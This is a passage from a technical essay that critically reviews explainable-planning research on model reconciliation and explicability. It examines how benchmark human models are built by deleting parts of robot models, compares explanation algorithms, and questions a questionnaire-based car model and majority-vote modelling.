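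The 2021 article by Sreedharan and colleagues suggests two ways to relax the assumption. One is the tolerance on cost, under which a plan passes if |C(π, M̂) − C\*(M̂)| < δ. If δ = 2, the Fetch plan passes in the supplied model without any explanation, because it costs only one action more than the best plan. But if the person already believes that moving requires crouching, the plan is invalid and its cost is infinite, so no tolerance makes it acceptable.

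The other suggestion is to consider the top K plans in the human model instead of a single best one. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) defines the formal problem as finding K plans such that no plan outside the set has a lower cost than one inside it, or every plan if fewer than K exist. Optimal planning is the case K = 1. A larger K could represent a person who thinks of a good plan but not necessarily the best. Ties make K awkward to choose, though. In the supplied Fetch model, the three-step plan comes first and several four-step plans with an idle tuck or crouch share second place, so a set of two may or may not include the robot's plan. The related problem of finding every plan up to a given cost avoids this difficulty.

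Either change is easy to make, because it affects only the test that ends the search. But the program still runs that test on the supplied model, so a missing belief about the gripper does as much harm as before. The designer also has to choose δ or K, which is another claim about the person that somebody ought to check. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) observes that the model could include the person's preferences and optimisation criteria, and that model reconciliation would then still apply. In practice, the designer would have to write those down too, and somebody ought to check them.

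Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, offer a more general account that explicitly distinguishes a person's beliefs from the explainer's model of them. A statement α explains a fact β for a person if, after revising their beliefs by α, the person believes β and their beliefs are still consistent. From the explainer's perspective, α explains β for the person if the explainer believes that this would happen. The account does not require people to draw every logical consequence of their beliefs, and it allows the explainer to be wrong about what a person believes or how they will revise their beliefs given new information.

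In these terms, a proof that an explanation is complete or monotonic concerns the robot's perspective. The theorems are sound but conditional. The person will find no better plan than the robot's if their model is M^R_h, they add each item exactly as the program does, and they can find the best plan in the resulting model. The proofs provide no evidence for the first condition, so they establish nothing about an actual person until somebody has compared the supplied model with what that person thinks.

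## Benchmarks made by deleting parts of the robot's model

Although a proof can start from any human model, a program needs a specific one in a file. For the experiments in their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues made human models by copying the robot's model and removing preconditions and effects at random. Sreedharan and colleagues reprinted the results in a 2021 article and used variations of this method to make the human models for its tests with uncertain models. Later comparisons between algorithms also used variations of it.

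### Twelve problems in three domains

The experiments use three standard test domains, with four problems in each. A hand rearranges stacks of blocks in BlocksWorld, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages in Logistics, and planetary vehicles collect samples and images in Rover. The altered copies of the robot's model lack ten items in BlocksWorld, ten in Rover and five in Logistics.

Each deletion applies to an action in its general form, so "move has precondition hand-tucked" counts as one item, however many pairs of locations the robot can move between. Ten such deletions are a lot for a small domain. The usual version of BlocksWorld has four actions with a total of 27 preconditions and effects, so the supplied human model lacks more than a third of them.

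Altered copies are convenient for testing a program. The experimenters make every difference between the models, so they know them all and can control how many there are. The two models also share a vocabulary automatically. The paper labels the full model difference "ground truth", which is accurate as a description of how the two files differ.

The table gives the number of items in each kind of explanation, with problems 1 to 4 in order.

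| Domain | Items deleted (MPE) | PPE | MME | MCE | Approximate MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 5, 8, 4, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Rover | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 9 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Logistics | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 3, 3 |

No MCE is longer than the MME for the same problem, which fits the definitions. Chakraborti and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that the MCE is shorter than the MME and the MME is far shorter than the full difference, but their table only partly supports it. The MCE is shorter than the MME in all four BlocksWorld problems, but the two are equally long in the other eight. In Logistics, both are as long as the full difference or nearly so.

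The plan patch explanation (PPE) can include too much or too little. In Rover it contains nine or ten items when one or two would be enough. In the third BlocksWorld problem it has four items, one fewer than the MME, so someone who has heard the whole PPE could still later learn a true fact that makes the plan look wrong.

Chakraborti and colleagues remark on how close the approximate MCEs come to the exact ones. The sizes are identical in ten of the twelve problems. In the last two Logistics problems, however, the approximate version stops at three items when the exact MCE has five, so those three-item explanations cannot be complete. The approximation finishes those two problems in 36 seconds instead of 95 to 100 because it stops too early, and it never saves more than about 14% on the other ten.

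### Search times

These are the times for the exact searches, rounded to the nearest second. The "preference" is the search's rule of first trying edits about actions in the two plans.

| Domain | MCE without the preference | MCE with the preference | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 35 / 178 / 35 / 168 | 19 / 127 / 12 / 73 | 1101 / 586 / 305 / 309 |
| Rover | 111 / 109 / 104 / 14 | 101 / 102 / 105 / 13 | 2093 / 2018 / 2102 / 3801 |
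| Logistics | 73 / 74 / 98 / 99 | 74 / 71 / 100 / 95 | 14 / 14 / 9 / 9 |

The preference saves between 29% and 66% of the time in BlocksWorld and almost nothing in the other two domains. The PPE sizes suggest that this is because nearly every deletion in Rover and Logistics was in an action the plan uses, which leaves the search little to postpone. In BlocksWorld, many deletions were in actions the plan doesn't use, and the largest saving is in problem 3, which has the smallest PPE. The preference's apparent usefulness therefore depends partly on where the random deletions fell.

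The MME times have a similar explanation. The MME search has to check every combination of items that the robot could safely withhold. For four BlocksWorld problems with ten deletions, Chakraborti and colleagues report that it expanded 128, 64, 32 and 32 models out of a possible 1,024. If these are the same four problems as in the tables, the robot could withhold 7, 6, 5 and 5 items, which gives 2⁷, 2⁶, 2⁵ and 2⁵ combinations, exactly the number of models expanded in each case. The times fall almost in proportion, from 1,101 seconds to 586 to a little over 300. Each additional deletion that makes no difference to the plan roughly doubles the time needed to find an MME.

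In Logistics, by contrast, at most one item can be withheld. Chakraborti and colleagues explain that for most of these problems, a single change to the robot's model is enough to spoil the plan, so the MME search ends almost immediately and takes less time than the MCE search.

In a separate test, they increased the number of deletions in BlocksWorld and timed the exact MCE search, in seconds:

| Items deleted | Possible models | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
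|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.0 | 109.4 | 15.4 | 110.2 |
| 7 | 128 | 7.3 | 600.1 | 23.3 | 606.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 48.4 | 6,849.9 | 264.2 | 6,803.6 |

Increasing the deletions from three to ten multiplies the time by about 22 in problem 1 and by more than 370 in problem 2, which then takes nearly two hours. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that the time grows exponentially and that even a modest number of differences can cause trouble. That seems right, but the number of deletions predicts the time for any one problem poorly. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that these human models differ from those in the earlier tables. If "problem 2" is the same task in both places, one random set of ten deletions took at most 178 seconds to explain and another took 6,850 seconds.

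One likely reason is the length of the explanation, since the search tests shorter ones first. With ten differences and each model tested once, the search finds a two-item MCE after 12 to 56 tests and a three-item MCE after 57 to 176. In the first set of BlocksWorld results, without the preference, the two-item explanations took 35 seconds and the three-item ones took about 170. If a set of deletions needed a six-item explanation, the search would run at least 639 tests.

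Altered copies are a reasonable tool for this kind of work. Tests on them show that the program returns explanations of a sensible size, that exact search soon becomes slow, and that an MME takes longer to find than an MCE when the robot can leave out a lot. A programmer can use these results without assuming that anyone thinks like the altered model.

### The 20% figure

In the best-known result from these experiments, Chakraborti and colleagues write that minimally complete explanations (MCEs) and minimally monotonic explanations (MMEs) are both much smaller than the total model difference, at around 20% of its size, "in certain domains". They take this as a reason to compute short explanations instead of giving people the full list of differences.

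The ratios by domain are:

| Domain | MCE as a share of the difference | MME as a share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rover | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| BlocksWorld | 20–30% | 30–50% |
| Logistics | 80–100% | 80–100% |

The figure describes both kinds of explanation only in Rover. In BlocksWorld it is about right for MCEs and too low for MMEs, and in Logistics it is wrong by a factor of four or five. The results show that a minimal explanation can be much shorter than the full difference or exactly as long, but they don't show which to expect with a real listener.

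The difficulty is that the experimenters control the denominator. In the Fetch robot example, the usual human model lacks three items: a (moving requires a tucked hand), b (moving requires crouching) and c (tucking lowers the torso). Suppose Fetch also has a camera, with actions for focusing it, taking a picture and sending the picture. None of these actions affects the arm, the torso, the block or the robot's location. A designer could delete seven of their preconditions and effects from the human model as well.

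| Items missing from the human model | Model difference | MCE | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 1 item (50%) | 1 item (50%) |
| a, b, c | 3 | 1 item (33%) | 2 items (67%) |
| a, b, c and seven about the camera | 10 | 1 item (10%) | 2 items (20%) |

In both the second and third rows, the person wonders about the tuck, and the robot should answer with item a. But from the second row to the third, the MCE falls from a third of the model difference to a tenth, and the MME reaches the reported 20%. More deletions about the camera could bring either ratio as close to zero as desired. Chakraborti and colleagues nearly make this point when they note in passing that the total model difference "can be arbitrarily large".

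They drew the deletions at random rather than picking irrelevant ones by hand, but they chose the domains, the number of deletions and the kinds of item that could be deleted. The table also has only one set of results for each problem, so it doesn't show how much the ratio would vary between random draws.

A deletion can be irrelevant even when it affects an action in the plan, unlike the camera's irrelevant items, which concern actions outside it. In Rover, almost all the deletions were in actions that the plan uses, yet eight or nine of the ten didn't matter. The same can happen in Fetch. Suppose picking up a block requires an empty hand, and the designer deletes that precondition. The robot's hand is empty at the start and there is only one block to carry, so the person's mistake makes no plan look better or worse. It might matter if there were two blocks.

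Later experiments show how much the size of an explanation depends on the way the human model is made. Ho and Tran tested the same three domains with six ways of altering the robot's model to produce the human model. For one BlocksWorld problem with a 16-step plan, the explanation has 2 items when they change the starting state and 11 when they remove nearly all the preconditions and effects of two actions. For a Rover problem with a 10-step plan, it has 4 items when they change the starting state and 41 when they remove whole actions. In both comparisons, the robot and its task stay the same and only the human model changes.

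Sreedharan and Bercher also change the starting state, by adding or deleting five facts at random. Their shortest explanations average 2.8 to 3.6 items in BlocksWorld, or 56–72% of the five changes, compared with 20–30% in 2017. In Rover they average 1.0 to 2.0 items, or 20–40%. The planning problems differ too, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the results make it hard to treat any single percentage as a property of BlocksWorld, and even harder to treat it as a property of people.

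### Missing facts and false beliefs

Deleting parts of the robot's model also limits the kinds of mistake that the human model can contain.

If the human model lacks only preconditions and delete effects, the robot seems more capable than it is. Any plan that works in the robot's model also works in the human model, because at every step the state in the human model contains all the facts in the robot's state, and perhaps some that should have been deleted, while the actions require the same facts or fewer. So C\*(M^R_h) ≤ C\*(M^R), and the person can object only that there is a shorter plan. In Ho and Tran's example of reversing two stacked blocks, the robot needs four steps, but a person who doesn't know that the hand must be holding a block before stacking it expects the task to take one.

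If the human model lacks only add effects, the robot seems less capable than it is. Every plan that works in the human model also works for the robot, so C\*(M^R_h) ≥ C\*(M^R). The robot's plan can't look wasteful to this person, because it is either optimal in their model or seems impossible. In another of Ho and Tran's examples, a person doesn't know that lifting one block off another leaves the lower block clear. The robot's plan has six steps, and to this person it fails at the third, where the robot lifts a block that they think is still covered.

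A random mixture of deletions can produce both complaints, so the 2017 benchmark covers people who expect too much of the robot as well as people who expect too little. It doesn't cover people who believe something that isn't in the robot's model. The passenger in Kulkarni and colleagues' autonomous car, for example, might think that changing lanes requires a long gap in the traffic. If the car's model has no such requirement, deleting parts of the model can't produce that belief. For the same reason, deletion can't produce the belief that Fetch's gripper opens when it tucks its arm.

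This has a consequence for the program, which one can infer from the published algorithm. The MCE search can remove items from the human model as well as add them, but after pure deletion every item in the human model is also in the robot model:

Γ(M^R_h) ⊆ Γ(M^R).

The human model starts with no false beliefs to remove, and the search adds only items from the robot's model, so the code that corrects false beliefs never has any to correct. The matching part of the MME search, which adds the person's false beliefs to the robot's model to test whether the plan still holds, is also unused. A programming error confined to either part would not have changed any number in the tables.

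Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments alter only the action model, but say that this "does not make any difference at all to the approaches" because they represent a model as a set of items. Their remark is about differences in the actions as opposed to the starting state or the goal, but it extends naturally to false beliefs, because removing an item from the set is one edit, just as adding one is.

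This is correct as a claim about what the method can handle. Sreedharan and colleagues give an example in which a robot's commander wrongly thinks that a path is clear, and the explanation includes removing that fact from the commander's model. Sreedharan and Bercher prove that for any pair of STRIPS models, one can construct another pair that differs only in the starting state and has matching explanations of the same length. The construction adds a marker fact for each disputed item. For example, "moving requires a tucked hand" becomes a rule that applies only if its marker is true at the start, and the two models then differ in whether the marker is true.

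The method can represent every kind of difference, but the sizes and times in the tables depend on which differences the experimenters introduced. Ho and Tran's explanations of 4 and 41 items for the same Rover plan come from a format that treats all items alike. The reply also doesn't address how people respond to explanations. The program counts "you didn't know that tucking lowers the torso" and "you are wrong that tucking opens the gripper" as one edit each, but an experiment without people can't show whether people accept a correction as easily as new information.

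Sreedharan and Bercher's benchmark adds facts as well as deleting them, so its human model includes false beliefs, though only about the starting state. This doesn't make the model more realistic. Facts added at random can contradict existing ones, for instance by placing a block both on the table and on top of another block. In the BlocksWorld problems, the optimal plans in the robot's and human's models differ in length by an average of more than ten actions, which is a large error for a person to make about a few stacks of blocks.

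The 2017 recipe has the same weakness, because it chooses deletions at random, regardless of which facts people find obvious. In the Fetch domain, it could delete the crouching requirement, which a newcomer might well not know. It could equally delete the effect that a robot that drives from location 1 to location 2 is no longer at location 1. The simulated person would then believe that the robot is in both places, and the program would still compute the shortest explanation for them.

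## How the choice of deletions changes comparisons between algorithms

The changes made to the robot's model to create the human model affect both how long a program takes and how long its explanations are, so they can determine which of two programs looks better. The clearest case is *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021), which compares a new program for finding shortest explanations with the 2017 search by Chakraborti and colleagues, using human models altered in several ways.

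### Explanations from two knowledge bases

The new program works with logical statements instead of planning models. It has one set of statements, called a knowledge base, for the robot and another for the person. Some fact φ follows from the robot's knowledge base but not from the person's. An explanation is a set of the robot's statements that makes φ follow from the person's knowledge base when added to it. The program looks for the explanation that adds the fewest statements.

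In planning, φ is the claim that no shorter plan exists. The program encodes this with a true-or-false variable for every fact and every action at every time step. If the plan has n steps, φ states that the goal is false at every step from 0 to n − 1. A separate test checks that the plan can run and reaches the goal at step n.

The paper illustrates the search with an example in bare letters, which is easier to follow in words. A robot takes the lift, and a person wonders why. The robot's knowledge base has five statements:

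1. The robot must take the lift or the stairs.
2. Taking the stairs requires legs.
3. The robot has no legs.
4. Taking the stairs requires a handrail.
5. There is no handrail.

The person knows only that the robot has no legs. The program assumes that the robot did not take the lift, and looks for a minimal set of robot statements that must be removed to make this possible. One such set is 2 and 4, because without them nothing rules out the stairs. Every explanation must therefore include 2 or 4. The program tries 2 alone, which isn't enough, because the person doesn't know that the lift and the stairs were the only options. Removing statement 1 would also make the assumption possible, so every explanation must include 1 as well. The program then tries 1 and 2 together, which works, and stops.

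A hitting set is a set with at least one member from each of these groups. The program always tries a smallest hitting set for the groups it has found so far, so the first one that works is a shortest explanation. The problem is as hard as before in theory (Σ₂ᵖ-complete). Vasileiou and colleagues attribute the gain in speed to the highly optimised logic solvers their program can use.

To handle false beliefs, the program first removes a minimal set of conflicting statements from the human model if the two knowledge bases contradict each other. However, its output lists only statements to add. The explanation is certain to work only for someone who has dropped the conflicting beliefs, but a real person would never be told which ones to drop. A later version, from 2024, also lists the statements to drop.

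### Eight altered copies of each problem

Vasileiou and colleagues compared the algorithms on four problems each from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover, the domains used in the 2017 experiments. They altered the human model for each problem in eight ways and stopped any run after 1,500 seconds. The table gives the range over the twelve problems, with times in seconds.

| Scenario | Missing from the human model | Items in explanation | 2017 search | New program |
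|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One random precondition of every action | 1–4 | 0.4–18 | 0.05–4 |
| 2 | One random effect of every action | 1–3 | 0.2–3 | 0.05–1 |
| 3 | One random precondition and one random effect of every action | 2–6 | 1–141 | 0.1–125 |
| 4 | Several random preconditions and effects of every action | 5–8 | always timed out | 0.2–136.5 |
| 5 | All preconditions | 5–8 | 129.5–356 | 0.2–145 |
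| 6 | Several random facts about the starting state | 1–12 | no times | 0.05–0.5 |
| 7 | All effects | 4–9 | no times | 0.2–150 |
| 8 | All actions | 6–12 | no times | 0.5–118, with one time-out |

In the first five scenarios, the new program is faster in 48 of the 60 possible comparisons, slower in five and level in seven. Vasileiou and colleagues say it is up to two orders of magnitude faster, which understates their own results, since one Logistics problem took 0.2 seconds instead of 271.

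The new program's advantage over the 2017 search depends heavily on the scenario. When each action lacks a single precondition or a single effect, the two programs finish within three seconds of each other in 23 of 24 cases. When each action lacks several of both, the 2017 search never finishes and the new program always does. The paper doesn't state how many are missing, so the scenario with the most one-sided result is also the hardest to reconstruct from the text.

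In the fourth BlocksWorld problem, the choice of deletions even changes the winner:

| Missing from the human model | 2017 search | New program |
|---|---|---|
| One precondition per action | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| One effect per action | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One of each per action | 9.5 s | 125.0 s |
| Several of each per action | over 1,500 s | 136.5 s |
| All preconditions | 273.5 s | 145.0 s |

In the usual four-action BlocksWorld, removing one precondition and one effect from every action leaves eight items missing, and removing all the preconditions leaves nine. The 2017 search is about thirteen times faster than the new program with eight missing, but takes nearly twice as long with nine. The number of missing items isn't the only factor, since the two deletions also remove different items. Anyone who had tested this problem with only the first three deletion recipes would have recommended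 the 2017 search.

The 2017 search slows down mainly as the number of deletions grows, whereas the new program has to handle a statement for every time step, so a long plan slows it down even when the person is missing very little. In *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022) therefore claim only that their approach is faster when explanations are long or when the knowledge base is small, as it is for short plans.

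Three of the eight scenarios have no comparison because the available code for the 2017 search failed on them. The code could not handle facts missing from the starting state. Chakraborti and colleagues had argued that their method treats such facts like any other difference, and its definitions do, but the program they released evidently did not. For human models without any effects or any actions, the code had errors that Vasileiou and colleagues could not fix, although they note that the method should handle these models in theory.

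The explanation lengths should also be compared with care. The 2017 search counts general items, such as "moving requires a tucked hand", while the new program works with statements about particular time steps, such as "moving at step 2 requires a tucked hand at step 2". The paper gives a single length per problem for both programs and doesn't explain how it matched the two counts.

### Which alteration resembles a person?

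Vasileiou and colleagues offer no evidence that any of these scenarios resembles a person. They defend two assumptions, both about the robot: that its model is correct and complete, and that the plan is optimal in that model. They present the scenarios only as ways to "tweak the user's model".

Some of the scenarios describe people with implausible beliefs. Someone who knows none of the preconditions thinks a robot can put down a block it isn't holding. Someone who knows none of the effects thinks nothing the robot does changes anything, so no plan could reach a goal that isn't already true. A person who knows of no actions is easier to imagine, as a complete newcomer, but most newcomers would probably guess that a robot with wheels can move.

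The scenario with facts missing from the starting state is probably the most realistic. It could represent someone who understands the robot but has out-of-date information about its surroundings, like the commander with an old blueprint in search and rescue. But the missing facts are random, whereas the facts missing from a commander's model would depend on what had changed since the blueprint was drawn. This is also one of the scenarios with no times for the 2017 search.

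The Fetch example doesn't fit any of the eight scenarios. The person in that example is wrong only about moving and tucking, whereas the scenarios that alter actions spread the changes over all the actions. People may well understand some of a robot's actions perfectly and others hardly at all.

The new program's value depends on how much people get wrong. If a typical observer is missing a handful of items, either program will usually answer within seconds, and a designer could choose between them on other grounds. If observers are missing dozens, the 2017 search may be unusable. Settling this would require measuring the number of differences in real people, but the benchmark fixes that number in advance.

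### Human models of formulas

The new program accepts any logical statements, so Vasileiou and colleagues also tested it on twelve formulas from competitions between logic solvers. Here φ was a set of facts true in every solution of the formula. They made four human models for each formula (Scenarios 9 to 12) by removing 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its statements. In each model, they also shortened the same percentage of statements by removing 20% of their alternatives.

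Shortening a statement has a different effect from deleting it, although both remove something. Each statement is a list of alternatives joined by "or", so removing an alternative makes the statement stronger. If "the parcel arrives on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday" becomes "the parcel arrives on Monday or Tuesday", the simulated person has acquired a belief that may be false, without forgetting anything.

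The program found an explanation in 46 of the 48 cases and ran out of time in the other two. The explanations contain between 3 and 708 statements. For one formula, the length rises from 177 to 708 statements, by exactly 177 for each further 10% of damage, so in this case it measures only how much the experimenters removed.

This is a reasonable test of a solver, and there was no earlier program to compare it with. But the "human model" here is only a copy of a competition formula with parts deleted. People don't have mental models of such formulas, and nobody would read an explanation made up of 708 logical statements.

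### The same recipe with random weights

Vasileiou and colleagues' 2024 paper on probabilistic explanations applies the same procedure to human models with weighted statements. Situations that satisfy statements with higher weights are more probable, and an explanation only has to raise the probability of φ.

If an explanation contradicts something the person believes, it must also specify which belief to give up. In one of the paper's examples, φ has a probability of 50% in the human model. The explanation would raise this to 100%, but the explanation itself has a probability of only 9% because it conflicts with one of the person's statements. Once the person treats that statement as false, the explanation's probability rises to 50%.

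The experiments use just over a hundred problems of three types: planning problems, scheduling problems and randomly generated formulas. Vasileiou and colleagues made five human models for each problem, roughly 520 in total, by removing between 10% and 50% of the robot's statements and shortening the same percentage, as in the solver-competition tests. They assigned the weights at random, so the weights don't measure anyone's actual certainty. The paper leaves to future work how a robot would acquire a weighted human model.

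For planning problems, this procedure produces stranger human models than the 2021 one. The 2021 procedure deleted parts of the actions before translating them into logic, while the 2024 procedure deletes from the translated statements, which mention individual time steps. A simulated observer of Fetch could therefore know that moving requires a tucked hand at step 2 but not at step 3. Shortening a statement can occasionally produce a sensible mistake. For example, one statement in the robot's model might be that its torso is down only if it was down before, the robot has just crouched, or the robot has just tucked its arm. Removing the last alternative produces an observer who thinks that tucking can't lower the torso. But another cut could produce an observer who thinks that the robot never moves at step 2.

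The paper measures how many problems each program solves within 500 seconds, how long it takes, and how many statements it adds and retracts. It compares the version without weights to the probabilistic one:

| Problems | Statements removed | Solved without weights (average time) | Solved with weights (average time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 25 (67.0 s) | 28 (59.7 s) |
| Planning | 50% | 22 (84.3 s) | 24 (89.9 s) |
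| Scheduling | 10% | 33 (51.4 s) | 33 (33.1 s) |
| Scheduling | 50% | 30 (34.4 s) | 30 (21.5 s) |
| Random formulas | 10% | 27 (30.4 s) | 21 (12.3 s) |
| Random formulas | 50% | 24 (3.8 s) | 20 (0.5 s) |

The probabilistic program solves more of the planning problems but fewer of the random formulas, where it often runs out of time looking for the most probable situations. Average times for random formulas fall steeply as the human model gets worse. This doesn't show that worse models are quicker to correct, because the averages leave out problems that timed out, and Vasileiou and colleagues found that the problems solved with worse models tended to be smaller and easier.

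Additions and retractions both increase with the damage. The retractions are an advance on the 2017 benchmark, which never required any. However, the false beliefs come from random cuts to formulas, so the results show that the program can find contradictions but don't show that it can find the kind people have.

### A warehouse with blocked cells and spilled oil

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* departs further from deletion. It uses four human models, three of a warehouse and one of a water-level monitoring system. In each case the person thinks a task is possible, but the robot's model contains no plan for it within a fixed number of steps, and the program has to explain why.

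The warehouse has 24 cells. The robot must carry a box to a target cell without running out of battery, and it can recharge at one cell on the way. In the illustrated problem the battery starts with 10 units, and each cell uses 2, or 4 if the floor is oily. The person doesn't know about some of the obstacles, so the human model has six more possible moves between cells than the robot's. The person also thinks the oily cells use only 2 units. The 2017 recipe could produce neither kind of mistake. In the water-level system the program finds no impossible moves to report, so the two models differ only in continuously changing quantities.

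These are the most natural mistakes in any of the benchmarks described here, since a visitor to a warehouse might easily not know about a spill. They are still the designer's invention, however, and the experiments involve no participants. The measurements are the number of routes in the human model, the reasons why each one fails, and the program's time and memory use. The results for the first warehouse problem are:

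| Longest plan allowed | Routes in the human model | Impossible moves reported | Infeasible stretches reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 s |
| 10 steps | 64 | 1 | 55 | 3 s |
| 15 steps | 98,862 | 3 | 41,513 | 13,119 s |

An infeasible stretch is a part of a route where the requirements, such as keeping some charge in the battery, can't all be met. The human model starts with the same mistakes in all three rows, but the full explanation grows from three items to more than 41,000 because the program considers longer routes and gives separate reasons for them. The two models differ only in six moves and the battery use of some of the 24 cells, so telling the person every difference would take at most a few dozen items. The person would then have to work out for themselves that no route is left.

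## Human models written by hand or from questionnaires

Random deletion produces human models without regard to which mistakes people are likely to make. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers wrote the human model with particular expectations or mistakes in mind. In one case, a simulated self-driving car, they asked people first. Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2016) tested the car alongside a delivery robot in *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*.

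### Eight questions about a car

The car shares a road with human drivers. It can accelerate, slow down, switch its turn signals on and off, wait at a stop sign and "squeeze" to the left or right. Three squeezes in a row make a lane change.

Twenty people with driving licences answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. For questions 7 and 8 they chose between two options.

| Question, in short | Yes, or first option | No, or second option |
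|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay in the centre of the lane unless changing lanes? | 16 | 4 |
| 2. Signal automatically before a lane change? | 20 | 0 |
| 3. Signal automatically when starting to swerve from the centre? | 9 | 11 |
| 4. Signal automatically when turning at a four-way stop? | 18 | 2 |
| 5. Slow down automatically when swerving off the centre? | 15 | 5 |
| 6. Slow down automatically for an obstacle ahead? | 17 | 3 |
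| 7. For a parked emergency vehicle: always move over, or judge the traffic and move over when possible? | 9 | 11 |
| 8. At a four-way stop: always wait until the intersection is clear, or go when it is the car's turn? | 15 | 5 |

The designer wrote the human model from the answers with a clear majority, which rules out questions 3 and 7.

For question 1, the designer added preconditions such as `(not (squeezingLeft ?x))`, where x is the car, to the actions for accelerating and slowing down. In the human model, a car that has started to change lanes therefore has to finish before it can speed up or slow down. This is a possible but not obvious reading of "stay in the centre unless changing lanes". It also fits badly with question 5, since it prevents the car from slowing down while it is off centre. Kulkarni and colleagues describe only two of their translations, so the designer may have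 handled question 5 differently.

A more basic mismatch is that the questions are about what a car should do, while a precondition determines what it can do. A driver who thinks that a car shouldn't accelerate halfway through a lane change still knows that it could. This hardly matters for explicable planning, because the driver will dislike the manoeuvre either way. It would matter for model reconciliation, because the program would tell the driver that the car can accelerate at that point, and the driver would still object.

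The paper also describes the translation of Question 8. In the robot's model, the car waits at a stop sign in three stages before it may cross. The human model has a single waiting action and doesn't require all three stages. The designer also gave the robot two versions of each crossing action, one with a higher action cost, so that the car could behave as people expected. The questionnaire thus influenced the robot model as well as the human one.

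Kulkarni and colleagues justify this change by saying that people preferred the second option, in which the car goes when it is its turn. But their table of votes shows that 15 people chose the first option and five chose the second. Either the table's two columns are swapped for this question, or the human model contains the view of a quarter of the participants.

### What a majority vote does to people who disagree

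Even if every count is right, a model made from six separate majorities may describe hardly anybody. The six questions with a clear majority drew 4, 0, 2, 5, 3 and 5 dissenting votes, 19 in total. If each of those votes came from a different person, only one of the twenty participants agreed with the majority on all six questions. If the dissenters overlapped as much as possible, 15 did. If answers to different questions were independent, the expected number is about seven. If the designer did encode the minority view on question 8, at most five participants held all the views in the model.

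A vote can also produce a model whose predictions are wrong for everyone. Suppose three observers vote on each of the three items in the Fetch robot example: a (moving requires a tucked hand), b (moving requires crouching) and c (tucking lowers the torso).

| Observer | Believes | Expects the robot to |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | a, b, c | pick up, tuck, move, put down |
| Ben | a | pick up, tuck, move, put down |
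| Cleo | b | pick up, crouch, move, put down |
| Majority model | a, b | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down |

Items a and b each get two votes out of three, and c gets one. The majority model therefore predicts a five-step plan that none of the three expects. A robot that followed this model to be explicable would carry out all five steps instead of its own optimal plan, and all three observers would think one step was unnecessary. If it had used its optimal plan, Ana and Ben would have found nothing odd.

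The problem arises from voting on each item separately when the items' consequences depend on each other. The designer could instead ask people which whole plan they expect, but their answers, like a norm, would not identify a single model.

Leaving out a question on which people disagree can also favour one answer. The designer seems to have made the human model by changing the car's own actions, so dropping question 3 presumably left the car's signalling rules in place. Those rules can agree with either the nine people who wanted a signal or the eleven who didn't, but not both. An annotated model, which can mark items as only possibly present, could allow for both answers.

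Kulkarni and colleagues observe that people share an intuitive model of movement, in which robots go in straight lines where possible, but that many other tasks have no widely accepted model. A majority vote will always produce a single model, even for those tasks. That model is a reasonable compromise for a car that strangers will each watch for a few seconds, but if the same passenger rides in the car every day, it would be better to base the model on that passenger's own answers.

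### An expert's model of a delivery robot

The second experiment used a physical Fetch robot that carries parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray between a kitchen, a reception area and an employee's desk. A domain expert supplied both models. The human model follows what Kulkarni and colleagues call "usual expectations of robots with similar form factor", and they don't mention asking anyone about these expectations. The human model's main feature is a higher cost for actions that look risky, such as carrying a cup and a device on the same tray.

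The example is odd because the risk is real. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the cup may tip over and spill its contents on the electronics. The robot's supposedly optimal plan carries the cup and the electronics together because its model penalizes that risk less. The human model seems more accurate here, so making two trips is sensible rather than a concession to a person's mistaken picture of the robot. A model reconciliation program given the same two files would give the person an explanation meant to dispel a justified worry.

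Kulkarni and colleagues report only the delivery experiment in the three-page 2019 conference version. The questionnaire, their best evidence about people's expectations, is in the longer paper.

### Three distances between plans

Even with a human model, the planner must estimate how odd a plan will look to the person. It can compare plan costs in the human model, but Sreedharan and colleagues object in their book that this requires knowing the person's costs exactly, and that people may care about more than cost. Kulkarni and colleagues instead measure three distances between the robot's plan and the expected one, and use people's ratings to learn how to combine them.

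They illustrate the distances with a robot crossing a grid. The person expects four moves, to the cells (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (5,4). Some cells have glass floors, which are hard for the robot to cross, so it makes six moves instead, to (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,5), (4,4) and (5,4).

| Distance | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 minus the share of distinct actions that occur in both plans. Here the plans share 3 of 7. | 4/7 |
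| Causal link | The same, but for links. A link is an action, a fact it makes true and the next action, which needs that fact. Here the plans share 1 of 7. | 6/7 |
| State sequence | Compare the states in order, score each pair from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), add 1 for each state left over in the longer plan, and divide by the longer plan's number of states. Without the last cell, this is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 5. | 4/5 |

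The action distance ignores order, while the state sequence distance is sensitive to timing. Both routes pass through (4,4), but the state sequence distance doesn't count this as a match because one route gets there third and the other fifth.

For the car, the designer also had to match actions by hand because the two models name some actions differently, and these matches can affect the result. If all three of the robot's waiting stages correspond to the human model's single wait, the action distance between them is zero, because it counts each distinct action once. Only the other two distances could then reflect the difference.

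### From distance to ratings

The car's regression was built up in these steps:

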